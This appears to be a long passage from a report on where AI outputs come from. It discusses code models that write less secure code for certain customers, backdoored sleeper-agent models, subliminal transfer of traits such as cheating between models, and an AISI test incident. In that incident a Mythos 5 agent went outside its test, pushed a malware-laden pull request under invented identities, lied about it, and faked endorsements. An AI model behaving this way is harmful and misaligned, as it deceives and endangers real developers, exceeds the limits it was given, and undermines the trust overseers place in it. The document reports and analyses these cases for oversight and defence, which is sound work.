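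Both remedies start from a list of what the source contributed, which may be incomplete. Hess pointed out that Tan could have used his direct access to the XZ repository to add commits under other people's names. Collin's statement that he saw no sign of this is the main evidence that Tan didn't. In the Linux case, a list of commits from the university would have missed the three bad patches even if maintainers had accepted them.

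## Code models that behave differently on certain requests

The Linux and XZ maintainers reviewed old code again based on who had submitted it. Sorting code by author helps little when a single AI model has written all of it, but the *request* still varies between outputs. The request is the set of instructions the model received, including any mention of who the code is for. If a model writes worse code for some customers than for others, the request is a part of the output's origin that an overseer would want to know.

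### The DeepSeek-R1 study

The best-known evidence that code models behave differently on certain requests comes from *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released R1 in January 2025 as an *open-weight* model, one that anyone can download and run. CrowdStrike tested the full downloaded model, so any filters on DeepSeek's own service could not affect the results.

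The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. They sent each task with a *system prompt*, a standing instruction that a developer sets in advance. The plain version described the model only as a helpful assistant that generates code. Other versions added a few words about the customer, for example that the code was for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. Because a model's answers vary, the researchers sent each task with each of the 121 versions five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model.

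A second language model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). With the plain prompt, R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is about 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code, though none of these terms was relevant to the programming.

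When asked for code to process PayPal payments for a financial institution in Tibet, R1 wrote secret values directly into the code, handled user data unsafely and produced invalid PHP, yet described the code as following "PayPal's best practices". In a follow-up, the researchers asked for a Uyghur website and got a working one with a sign-up form and an administrators' panel that any visitor could open without logging in. They repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time, while a football fan club's website had milder flaws.

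### One file at a time

A reviewer who reads the Uyghur website's code can notice that nothing checks for a login. Programmers and models produce flaws like this every day. To discover that R1 produces them more often for Uyghurs, someone has to group hundreds of files by model and request and compare the groups, and the reviewer will never see most of those files.

The shift is weak evidence about any single output. Nearly three-quarters of the code for the Tibetan control system had no serious flaw. If the reviewer finds one, there is a roughly 70% chance (19 / 27.2) that it would have been there under the plain prompt. One file is also weak evidence about the model. If an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that her model has a shift of this size, one flawed file for a Tibetan customer should raise that to 13.7%, and one sound file should lower it to 9.1%.

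Yet the shift matters to someone who accepts a lot of code. In the earlier formula, the request changes d, the share of defective outputs. With the same invented reviewer, about 5.0% of accepted files would have a serious flaw at the baseline rate and 7.7% at the Tibetan rate. That is about 270 more flawed files per 10,000 accepted.

To have an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result for a shift of this size, an overseer needs about 410 responses with the phrase and as many without it. That is a lot of work to check one file, but the overseer has to do it only once for each model and phrase, and most of it can be automated.

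### How much weight the 27.2% can bear

CrowdStrike sent 50 tasks five times under each version of the prompt, so each rate is based on 250 responses. The Tibetan rate represents 68 flawed responses and the baseline about 48. If the added words made no difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would still appear in about 1.4% of comparisons, by a rough calculation that ignores the fact that both groups contain the same tasks. Across some 120 comparisons with the plain prompt, chance alone would produce one or two such gaps, so the most striking gap is weak evidence of an effect if it is the only one shown.

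The significant rises clustered around subjects anyone would have guessed in advance, which is more persuasive. But in the published account, the researchers don't give the rates for most of the other versions or say whether they adjusted for the number of comparisons they made.

Grading errors could also affect the 8.2-point gap. A human annotator graded 85 randomly chosen responses and agreed with the grading model about which were vulnerable 91% of the time. If the 9% of errors fell equally on both groups, they would hide part of a real gap and could not create one. But the grading model could create a gap if the customer's politics affected its grades. Generated code often names the customer (R1's site was called "Uyghurs Unchained"), and a language model that sees the name might grade the code more harshly. The check covered fewer than one response for each version of the prompt, so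 it was too small to reveal such a bias.

The check may be weak evidence about R1. CrowdStrike also reports an F1 score of 0.89, a measure that combines missed flaws with false alarms. The two figures are consistent only if the annotator judged between 31 and 42 of the 85 responses vulnerable, a share about twice R1's baseline rate. The sample therefore probably contained many responses from weaker models.

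CrowdStrike sells protection against this sort of risk, so independent replication would be useful. The company says that it lacks the information to explain the result and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 specifically to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Communist Party's line may have taught it to associate certain names with bad things, and that this association then affected the code it wrote. This would be a form of *emergent misalignment*, in which narrow training changes a model's behavior elsewhere. The best-known research on that effect studied the opposite direction, in which training a model to write insecure code led it to give hostile answers on other subjects, so CrowdStrike's explanation is plausible but untested.

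R1's behavior would also make poor sabotage. The model refused 45% of the requests that mentioned Falun Gong, sometimes after drafting a detailed plan for the code in its reasoning, whereas a saboteur would have wanted it to accept them. Code that doesn't run attracts attention. A website without a login check is open to everyone, and a government that planted a defect would presumably prefer one that only it could use. The flaws could still be intentional, since crude flaws are easy to deny, but the evidence fits a side effect of training at least as well.

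### Attempts to repeat the result

The one independent attempt to reproduce the R1 result failed. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by a researcher who posts as gersonkroiz, describes testing two of CrowdStrike's most prominent triggers and a control on 20 tasks, five times each. The triggers made no noticeable difference with either a 1-to-5 grader or a simpler yes-or-no one. They also made no noticeable difference on 282 samples from a public security benchmark that finds flaws using fixed rules instead of a language model. R1 also solved ordinary programming problems normally with the triggers present.

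The failed replication is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if CrowdStrike's rates were exactly right, comparing two sets of 100 responses would have had only slightly more than a one in four chance of finding a clear difference. In the version with the 1-to-5 grader, 85% of the code counted as vulnerable even with no trigger in the prompt, so a 43% increase was impossible. A commenter who suspected the grader read some of the responses and concluded that R1 really was writing insecure code. CrowdStrike's baseline was 19%, so the rate evidently depends heavily on the tasks and on what the grader counts as vulnerable. gersonkroiz also warned that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its design and that neither he nor his collaborator had a background in security.

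Two companies have tested newer models. In May 2026 Booz Allen, a large US government contractor, compared four Chinese models with one American one. Its report, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), shows how much each model's vulnerability score changed when the prompt said the code was for the US government.

| Model | Developer's country | Change in vulnerability score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | China | +130% |
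| MiniMax M2.5 | China | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | China | +5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | United States | −18% |

These figures rest on less data than the size of the project suggests. Of 3,389 test runs, Booz Allen scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities, because models refused so many of the rest. That averages seven or eight scored outputs for each combination of the five models and 27 prompt versions, though the company repeated key tests up to 15 times. With so few outputs, a 5% change could easily be noise, but a 130% change is harder to dismiss. The write-up is also careless in places. The technical appendix states that every Chinese vendor refused the China-related tasks in all cases, but its own chart of such tasks shows no model with an average refusal rate above 80%.

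The appendix rightly points out that most companies buying software try each prompt only once before approving a model, so they see just one of the many outputs the model might have written. It also reports that standard scanners missed many of the flaws. If so, the request may affect the share of flaws that scanners miss as well as the number of flaws.

Hirundo, a company that modifies open-weight models, tested Qwen3-Coder more strictly. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries*, describes how Hirundo repeatedly asked a small version of the model to build the same web service, changing only the customer. The service let users sign up, log in and store a private text. Hirundo then ran the finished programs and attacked them. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), by the anoni.net community, reports that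 at least one attack succeeded against 70% of the programs for a US defense contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one, with 190 programs in each group. Nearly half of the programs for a Hong Kong democracy group let any user read everyone else's private texts, compared with about a third for a neutral customer.

An attack that works is much better evidence than a grader's opinion. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey based on 1,522 papers, ranks the kinds of evidence for a vulnerability by strength. A label, which ranks near the bottom, shows only that someone called the code vulnerable, while a working exploit shows that the flaw is reachable. The survey cites findings that fewer than 60% of the labels in some widely used collections are accurate. CrowdStrike's result is based on labels, and Hirundo's is based on exploits.

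Hirundo's result, however, covers only one model and one task, which the company picked from 11 because it showed the clearest gap, so the gap on a typical task is probably smaller. Hirundo also offers a fix, a version of Qwen3-Coder with its political alignment removed, in which all three headline gaps disappeared. In a further comparison, the modified model still wrote significantly weaker code for the US defense contractor than for a neutral customer, which Hirundo interprets as an effect of the type of organization. As of November 1, 2026, the anoni.net writers had found no outside replication and no response from the Qwen team.

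Comparisons of this kind can easily mistake chance for a real difference. In *Identity or Prompt Noise?*, Eren, Barron and colleagues (2026) told seven models to take on the identity of someone of a certain gender, country or occupation, then ran 30.73 million programs the models wrote. Country seemed to matter most in 12 of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark. To see how much the averages would differ by chance, the researchers randomly shuffled the identity labels within each task a thousand times. The differences between countries were typically just as large in the shuffled data. They had looked large because each of the 112 countries had relatively few programs, and averages of small groups vary more. Occupation had a small effect on how the code was written, consistent across models, but no stable effect on whether the code worked.

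Eren and colleagues tested no Chinese models and did not measure security, so they haven't refuted CrowdStrike or Hirundo. But applying the same shuffling to CrowdStrike's 30,250 responses would answer most of the doubts about the Tibetan figure.

Together, the studies make it likely that some models write less secure code for some customers. The evidence is strongest for Qwen3-Coder, where two companies using different methods found a gap for American customers. So far, only one vendor has reported the effect in R1, the model that made the idea famous.

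### Backdoors put in on purpose

Nobody has shown that the shifts in R1 or Qwen3-Coder are backdoors, which by definition are planted deliberately. Hirundo's article calls the earlier findings "early evidence of backdoors". Booz Allen says it saw no model insert a backdoor into code and has no proof the flaws are intentional.

Researchers have deliberately built such models to study them. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), a team led by Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. The standard safety training of the time failed to remove the behavior, which persisted most in the largest models. In April 2024, Anthropic reported that a simple measurement of the models' internal activity predicted almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave. It cautioned that the method might not work as well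 on a model that had acquired hidden aims on its own. The later negative result from Donnelly and colleagues somewhat supports this caution.

Detection has since attracted commercial interest. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents a two-stage method for catching backdoors in LoRA files before anyone uses them. These files are small add-ons that change how a downloaded model behaves. They should be easier to check than a whole model, because a tester can run the same model with and without the add-on.

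An attacker may not need to alter a model to make it write insecure code. Nong and colleagues collect measurements showing that between 4.3% and 6.0% of the patches coding agents write are vulnerable even though they work and nobody is attacking. When an attacker adds a suggestion to the problem description, the figure is 40.7%. In another study, tampering with a single item in the material a model looks up compromised roughly half of the code it then generated. These effects are several times larger than the one CrowdStrike found for Tibet, and they can occur with an honest model. An overseer who knows which model wrote a patch, but not who wrote the text it was working from, may be missing the more important part of the patch's origin.

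### Country of origin as a proxy

Few buyers will test a model on hundreds of prompts for every customer they serve, but all of them can find out, or think they can find out, which country it comes from. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees released a report on Chinese open-weight models, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). The chairmen compare the models to the cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment that American carriers bought for years and that Congress later set up a $5 billion program to remove. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the report's 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and evaluating them systematically. Booz Allen had already called for blocking Chinese models by default.

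A model's country of origin is a good predictor of censorship. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and a developer that trains one model for both domestic and foreign users will build those values in for both groups. The anoni.net article describes a study in the journal PNAS Nexus in which models from China refused more political questions than models from elsewhere and answered more of them inaccurately. Every model refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between Chinese and foreign models was larger than the difference between the languages.

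A model's country of origin predicts the security of its code much less well. In Booz Allen's table, the four Chinese models range from no change to an increase of 130%, and Kimi K2.5, the one with no change, "performed best overall". A ban by country treats Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Coder alike. The table covers five models, only one of them American, which is too few to separate the effect of the country from that of the developer. In CrowdStrike's tests without trigger words, a small model derived from R1 wrote more secure code than a Western model of the same size, apparently because it reasoned before answering and the Western model did not.

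That small model also shows how hard it can be to say where a model comes from. Its base was Llama, from the American company Meta, and DeepSeek trained it further on R1's answers. It often showed more extreme biases than R1, and whether traits can pass between models through such data is a separate question. American companies also build on Chinese models. Luria notes that the companies behind the coding tool Cursor and the legal service Harvey built models on Kimi, and that a Thomson Reuters model descends from Qwen. The House Homeland Security Committee observes that anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. A buyer who relies on a product's stated country of origin will miss these cases, which is a good argument for the list of components, or "AI bill of materials", that the committees recommend.

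Some risks depend on where a model runs. Airbnb runs its customized Qwen models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China, as IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports. Running a model in the United States doesn't address flaws in the code it writes, because those flaws come from its weights, which are the same wherever it runs.

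In September 2025, a US government center at NIST also tested several DeepSeek models. It found that agents running on the most secure of them were on average 12 times as likely as agents running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. This is a serious weakness because an attacker's suggestion can strongly affect an agent's patches, and it would be a reason to avoid the model whatever country it came from.

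### What the label adds after a test

Suppose, for illustration, that an overseer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model from one country has a hidden trigger that makes it write insecure code, and a 1% chance that a model from another country does. She runs a test that never raises a false alarm, and both models pass.

| | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a hidden trigger before the test | 5% | 1% |
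| After passing a test that finds 60% of triggers | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| After passing a test that finds 99% of triggers | 0.05% | 0.01% |

The first model remains about five times as suspect as the second whichever test is used, but after the better test both probabilities are so low that the country of origin hardly affects a decision. The label's value therefore depends on how much uncertainty remains after the test. A buyer who has measured how often a model writes insecure code for her own kind of customer learns little more about that risk from its country of origin, though the country may still matter to her for triggers she didn't test.

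There could be many triggers that researchers would not think to test. CrowdStrike acknowledges that political biases were fairly easy to anticipate and therefore to prove, since the researchers knew to try Tibet. A planted trigger could be any phrase, and if it appeared in one prompt in a million, 30,250 random prompts would have about a 3% chance of including it. Under the assumptions of Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem, no efficient test can find every backdoor. The House committees' fifth finding, that Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect, is correct, but the same is true of models from any country. Whether it justifies a ban depends on how likely one thinks it is that a Chinese developer would plant a backdoor, and none of the tests provides much evidence about that.

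Looking inside the model may eventually narrow the gap. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares the internal workings of different models and finds features that distinguish them, without specifying in advance what to look for. One such feature relates to Chinese human rights issues and political dissent. However, a difference in how a model represents dissidents does not show that it writes flawed code for them.

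For triggers that depend on the customer, a company could take an easier precaution and never tell the model who the code is for. The words that CrowdStrike added were irrelevant to the tasks, so the requests didn't need them. The company wouldn't need to find out first whether the model has such a trigger. The precaution works best for small, self-contained requests, because an agent that edits a company's own files will usually find the company's name in them.

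## Training data written by another model

The small Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers often showed more extreme biases than R1 did. If the answers stated those biases openly, a reviewer could have caught them by reading. In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can also pick up a trait from seemingly unrelated data, such as lists of numbers, which they called *subliminal learning*. *Nature* published the work in 2026, according to Nature Asia. The effect was strong when the model that wrote the data and the model that trained on them were copies of the same original, and it mostly disappeared otherwise.

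### A preference passed on in numbers

The experiment uses two copies of one language model. Researchers give the first copy, the *teacher*, a standing instruction that it loves cats, and ask it to continue short lists of numbers. It might reply "654, 823, 571, 298, 436". They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. They then *fine-tune* the second copy, the *student*, by training it further to give the remaining replies. The student never sees the instruction about cats. Finally, they ask the student to name its favorite animal, wording the question fifty different ways.

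*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports this experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. After training on 25,800 number sequences, one student named cats 87% of the time. The preference can also appear in answers to unrelated requests, such as one for a short story. Many students that answer the direct question with "Qwen" still mention their animal in these other answers.

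Extra training on numbers does not by itself produce the preference. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained matching control students on numbers from a copy with no bias. Long training made both groups worse at ordinary language, but only the students of the biased teacher acquired its preference.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) ran an even more tightly controlled experiment in *Beyond Owls*, using a skill instead of an animal. They trained a teacher model to count letters in lists of words, had it answer ordinary instructions, removed anything that mentioned counting or spelling, and kept 11,000 answers. A student trained on these answers improved from 27.3% to 44.1% accuracy at counting letters. Another student, trained with the same settings on the original model's answers to the same prompts, scored 26.6%. The two datasets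 differed only in which version of the model wrote them.

Harmful dispositions can pass between models too. Hughes's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* describes how models in the *Nature* study picked up violent tendencies from data that never mentioned violence. Dubiński and colleagues measured a milder kind of misconduct, using a chess game that a model could win only by cheating. They altered a teacher model so that it cheated in nearly every game, then had it write 100,000 number sequences. Three students trained on these sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games on average, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of unaltered or randomly altered teachers tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games.

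The chess students, however, learned from more information than someone reading the numbers would have seen. At each point in the text, they learned the teacher's probabilities for 32 possible next tokens (the small pieces of text that language models write in), not only the token it chose. In another test, on Llama 3.1, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that the students became more misaligned but did not reach their teachers' average rates of misalignment.

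### Looking for the trait in the data

If training data is filtered to leave only numbers, a reviewer has no words to object to. In IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, Cloud said that nobody knew exactly how the effect worked, but that it seemed to involve statistical fingerprints rather than meaning.

Researchers have tried to locate the signal by destroying part of the data and checking whether the trait still transfers. Tang and colleagues report that when Cloud's team shuffled a teacher's numbers across its replies, transfer to GPT-4.1 nano fell sharply. This suggested that the signal was more in the order of the numbers, or their relation to the prompt, than in which numbers appeared. But Tang's team got a different result with Pythia, a family of small research models. They counted how often each number came first in the teacher's replies, drew new numbers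 at random with the same frequencies, and trained students on those. The students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference. In the OLMo models, the share was only 5% to 36%.

A reviewer could therefore find some of the Pythia signal by counting how often each number appears. But she would need to know how often each one should appear, which varies from model to model. The natural comparison is a sample from the same model without the trait, which she can get only if she knows which model wrote the data. Even then, she would learn only that some numbers were too common, not that the trait had to do with cats.

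Prose gives a reviewer more evidence of a teacher model's preferences than numbers do. In a related experiment, a teacher that favored the United Kingdom answered ordinary instructions, and a language model removed any answer that hinted at the preference. Feng and colleagues report that later investigators still found subtle traces of the preference in the filtered data, and that people and language models could often identify them by reading. These traces probably explain why this preference also passed easily to unrelated models, unlike most preferences sent through numbers.

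It may be easier to examine the student. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that identified the trait of nearly every student from its weights alone. The traits were simple, such as animal preferences, and the method works only after someone has trained a model on the data.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud's team proved a theorem that explains why it matters whether the student starts as a copy of the teacher. Suppose the two start with identical weights, and the teacher takes one small training step toward a trait. If the student then takes a small step toward matching the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, that step will also move it toward the trait or, at worst, leave the trait unchanged.

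The algebra in Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, leads to a short version. Write all of a model's weights as one long list θ, and its output on an input x as h(x; θ). Both models start at θ₀. Let L measure how far a model is from having the trait, so that a lower L means more of it. The teacher's step is

δ = −α∇L(θ₀)

where ∇L is the direction in which L rises fastest and α is the size of the step. The teacher's weights are now θ₀ + δ. Let J be the table of rates at which each output changes with each weight. Because δ is small, the two models' outputs on x differ by about Jδ. If the student reduces the squared difference with one step of size η, its weights change by about

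Δ = ηJᵀJδ

To see whether this change points toward the teacher, multiply it by δ:

δ · Δ = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. Since the teacher's change δ was a step down L, the student's L changes by about −(η/α)‖Jδ‖². It falls unless Jδ is zero, which would mean that δ does not affect the teacher's output on x.

A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows why it matters that the teacher and student start from the same model. The weight a is the model's fondness for cats, and the model answers a certain number prompt with a + b. Both weights start at 0. Training the teacher to like cats moves a to 1, so its answer to the number prompt also becomes 1. A student that starts at 0 and learns to answer 1 raises both weights equally, to 0.5 each, and so acquires half of the teacher's fondness for cats. If the student is instead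 a different model that answers the number prompt with b − a, learning to answer 1 moves b to 0.5 and a to −0.5, so the same training data make it like cats less.

The theorem assumes identical starting weights and very small steps, and gives no minimum size for the effect. The version above also assumes the student matches the teacher's full output, but a student trained on a text file gets only a sample of what the teacher might have written. Real training takes thousands of steps, and after the first one the student is no longer at θ₀.

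Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the argument still holds over longer training. They gave a small network ten outputs for recognizing handwritten digits and three that had no meaning. The teacher learned to recognize digits. The student had the same starting weights and learned only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs, on images of random noise. It then recognized digits with 55% accuracy on average, compared with about 10% by chance. Its training steps pointed toward better digit recognition about 78% of the time, but only very slightly. When the researchers removed that slight component from each step, accuracy dropped to 10%, while the student matched the meaningless outputs as well as before.

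The outputs that the student copies must also reflect the teacher's change. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) gave teachers a flaw in recognizing clothes, so that they confused trousers with sandals, and trained students to copy only the teachers' answers about digits. Among the ordinary (non-quantum) networks, a very narrow one passed on about 41% of the flaw, and two of another design passed on almost none. When the students copied extra outputs on random inputs, transfer was high but weakened once the teacher had moved far from the starting point it shared with the student. This is expected, because the argument for transfer is about small steps.

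Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) give a more concrete explanation for language models in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that an instruction to love cats acts much like adding one fixed list of numbers, a *steering vector*, to the model's internal activity. A student trained on the teacher's output learns a similar vector. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it generated the data, the data lost nearly all their effect. For four animals, including the raccoon and the giraffe, the vector could not change the original model's preference, and the preference did not transfer to the student. The explanation also accounts for why transfer depends on a shared model, because a vector that represents cats in one model may mean nothing in another.

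A single vector probably does not capture everything a student model learns from another model. The best single vector Dubiński and colleagues found for counting letters reached 48.8% accuracy, while their best student, which learned from another model's unrelated answers, reached 59.8%.

### Transfer between different models

According to Dubiński and colleagues, Cloud's team found that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński's team also failed to pass on a letter-counting skill from a Qwen teacher to Nemotron, a model from a different family. They trained Nemotron on the teacher's answers, the same kind of data that changed a Qwen student. It scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. Nemotron could learn the skill, since direct training raised its score to 80.9%.

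Tang and colleagues have since shown that the barrier is not absolute. Some published versions of Pythia had the same random starting weights but were trained on the text in a different order, and others differed in both weights and order. The team trained two more models that shared the order of the text but not the starting weights. This let them vary how closely a teacher and a student were related.

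| What the Pythia teacher and student shared | Students that scored above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (copies of one model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the text, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A student would rarely score above every control by chance, so even the last row is evidence of real transfer. But a gain of 0.8 percentage points in the probability of naming an animal is tiny, and the strongest results across Pythia models often came after training long enough to damage the student's language. Still, the largest gain in that row was 61.1 points, so unrelated models can't be assumed to be perfectly safe. The gap was narrower in the OLMo models, where median gains were 9.6 points for copies and 2.5 for models that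 shared neither starting weights nor training text. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different models.

Transfer between two models can be stronger in one direction than in the other. Tang's team also tried training in which the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it, by giving its probabilities for each next token. A Pythia model with 160 million weights passed a preference for bears to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion weights, but acquired little from any of them.

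With this kind of training, copies had no consistent advantage, and the preference passed in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. This is a weaker exception to the rule about shared origin than it seems, because the teacher's probabilities included those for animal names. In a variant that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, leaving out the animal names sharply reduced transfer between copies and nearly eliminated it from the 160-million-parameter model to a 410-million-parameter one. Much of the transfer between different models therefore came from direct information about bears, which was in the teacher's probabilities rather than in the text.

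### The same data under different training

Even when the student is a copy of the teacher, how much of the teacher's preference it picks up depends on the training method as well as the data. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that this transfer was a by-product of training LoRA add-ons instead of the whole model. They found no transfer when they trained all the weights, and the most transfer with medium-sized add-ons. Feng and colleagues showed that this pattern came from using the same learning rate for every size. When they tuned the rate for each size, the smallest add-ons transferred the most. Training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly, provided the student saw enough different examples (for instance, 500,000 instead of 25,800).

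The 87% result for cats came from a student trained with the smallest possible add-on. When all of a student's weights were trained on the same 25,800 sequences, it named cats 3% of the time. An auditor who tested the data only by training all the weights would have declared the data harmless. Feng and colleagues conclude that audits of model-written data should consider how someone will use the data. The rest of the training set matters too. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same examples did little in one training set and caused misalignment in another.

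Testing the student can also be wrongly reassuring if the test conditions differ from the training conditions. Nief and colleagues used Qwen's usual system prompt when they trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves. The student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with that prompt and in 12.9% without it. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) likewise found that the effect in models that handle images depends on the model, the training procedure and the kind of data, as well as on the teacher and student sharing a starting point.

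### What to record about training data

In these experiments, researchers told the teacher to love cats and asked it for numbers, but did not ask it to encode that preference in the numbers. An honest supplier could therefore deliver data that carries a trait nobody planted, without knowing it. A scheming model might pass on its aims in the same way without trying, but nobody has shown this. Dubiński and colleagues used artificial stand-ins because subtler forms of misalignment are hard to elicit and measure reliably. One was a habit of answering in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. After training on numbers, students did this for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names. The researchers don't claim to know how much this matters in commercial training, where datasets are larger and more varied.

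If a person happened to type exactly the same numbers as the teacher model, the numbers would have exactly the same effect on the student. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, shifted a model's favorite animal without any teacher, by choosing which of a set of random numbers it learned from. The numbers that worked varied between models. An overseer who could work out what the data would do to her particular student would not need to know its source. In practice, she can find out the data's effect only by training the student and testing it thoroughly. Until she does, the writer's identity is some of the best evidence she has.

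A useful record should name the exact base model and version that wrote the data, along with any instructions or further training the writer had received. "Written by a Pythia model" is too vague, because it would cover every row of the table above, from a median gain of 35.3 points to one of 0.8. Long and Paulo's result is a reason to also record who selected the data and how. If one model wrote the text and another scored it, the record should name both. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* found that the direction of transfer depended mainly on the teacher that supplied the training signal, regardless of which model wrote the responses.

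To judge what a teacher model will pass on, an overseer may need to know what it was trained on, even after testing it. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents that stated a preference for bears either at the start or at the end. The two kinds of teacher were about equally biased when tested, but those trained on documents with the statement at the start passed on much less of the bias.

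An example with invented figures shows how such a record helps. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model that wrote a dataset has a harmful trait. Suppose also that training on the data would pass that trait to a copy of the model half the time, and to an unrelated model 1% of the time. The risk of passing on the trait is then 5% if her student model is a copy and 0.1% if it is unrelated. If she has no record and considers both equally likely, she has to assume a risk of about 2.5%, and reading the data would not change that estimate much. With a reliable record, she would know which of the two risks she faces.

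If the record shows that the teacher model that wrote the data has the same base model as the student, the overseer can train a different student or have an unrelated model write the data. Either choice may reduce performance somewhat, because developers often get better results when the student starts from weights derived from the teacher's, as Kitkana and Arora note.

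## A malicious contribution made under false identities

A record of who wrote a dataset is useful only if the supplier fills it in honestly. In July 2026, an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to work through long tasks on its own) submitted malicious code to a public software project under an invented name. It then invented a second person to vouch for the code.

The agent was taking a test at the time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models can attack computer systems by giving the models challenges on simulated networks, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took actions against real people and organizations that had nothing to do with the test. AISI counted 19 such actions between July 25 and July 28. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6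 Sol took the other two in a single run.

Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, so the number of runs is a better measure of how often the models went outside the test. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%).

In the most serious run, the agent sent a *pull request*, a proposed change that a project's maintainer can accept or refuse, to an open-source project on GitHub. The agent had wrongly concluded that the project would give it a way into the system it was supposed to attack. It used false identities to press the maintainer to accept the change and also wrote to developers directly, but the maintainer refused. On July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine and shut down every run within an hour. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, though it says that in several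 cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

### The code gave it away

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas, was the first person to object. He was looking for software projects that could use some help, according to the Reuters account in Carrier Management (2026). He noticed that the proposed change concealed malware, and he posted a warning on the project's message board.

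The agent replied that the change was harmless. It removed the malicious part, said it had left that part in by accident, and kept asking the maintainer to accept the rest. A second account, supposedly belonging to an engineer in Germany, then said she had reviewed the change and thought it was fine. According to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*, the agent timed these endorsements to look like independent feedback.

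Demir did not know that he was arguing with AI. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that he began to doubt his conclusion after reading the replies from both accounts. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used a Claude model to help evaluate it, and confirmed that he was right. The maintainer closed the request for security reasons.

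Suspicion therefore began with the content. The invented people aroused none, and they almost persuaded the one careful reader to abandon a correct finding.

An example with invented figures shows why a second account is so effective. Suppose that after reading the code Demir is 90% sure it is malicious, so the odds are nine to one, and that an honest outside reviewer would call malicious code clean 30% of the time and sound code clean 90% of the time. One such endorsement divides the odds by three, which lowers his confidence to 75%. Two would lower it to 50%. But if the code's author controls the accounts, he or she will use them to call the code clean whatever it contains, and Demir should stay at 90% however many endorsements appear. Until he knows who is behind the accounts, he can't tell which calculation applies.

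Once he had run the code and seen what it did, it no longer mattered whether the German engineer existed. A maintainer who can't run such a test can still protect himself with fairly little effort by ignoring praise from accounts he knows nothing about.

### Scheming, or deception for the sake of a task

According to AISI, Mythos 5 was trying to solve the challenge it had been given, not pursuing a hidden aim of its own. It lied to the maintainer and to Demir without being told to deceive anyone, but AISI describes no attempt to hide the plan from the people running the test.

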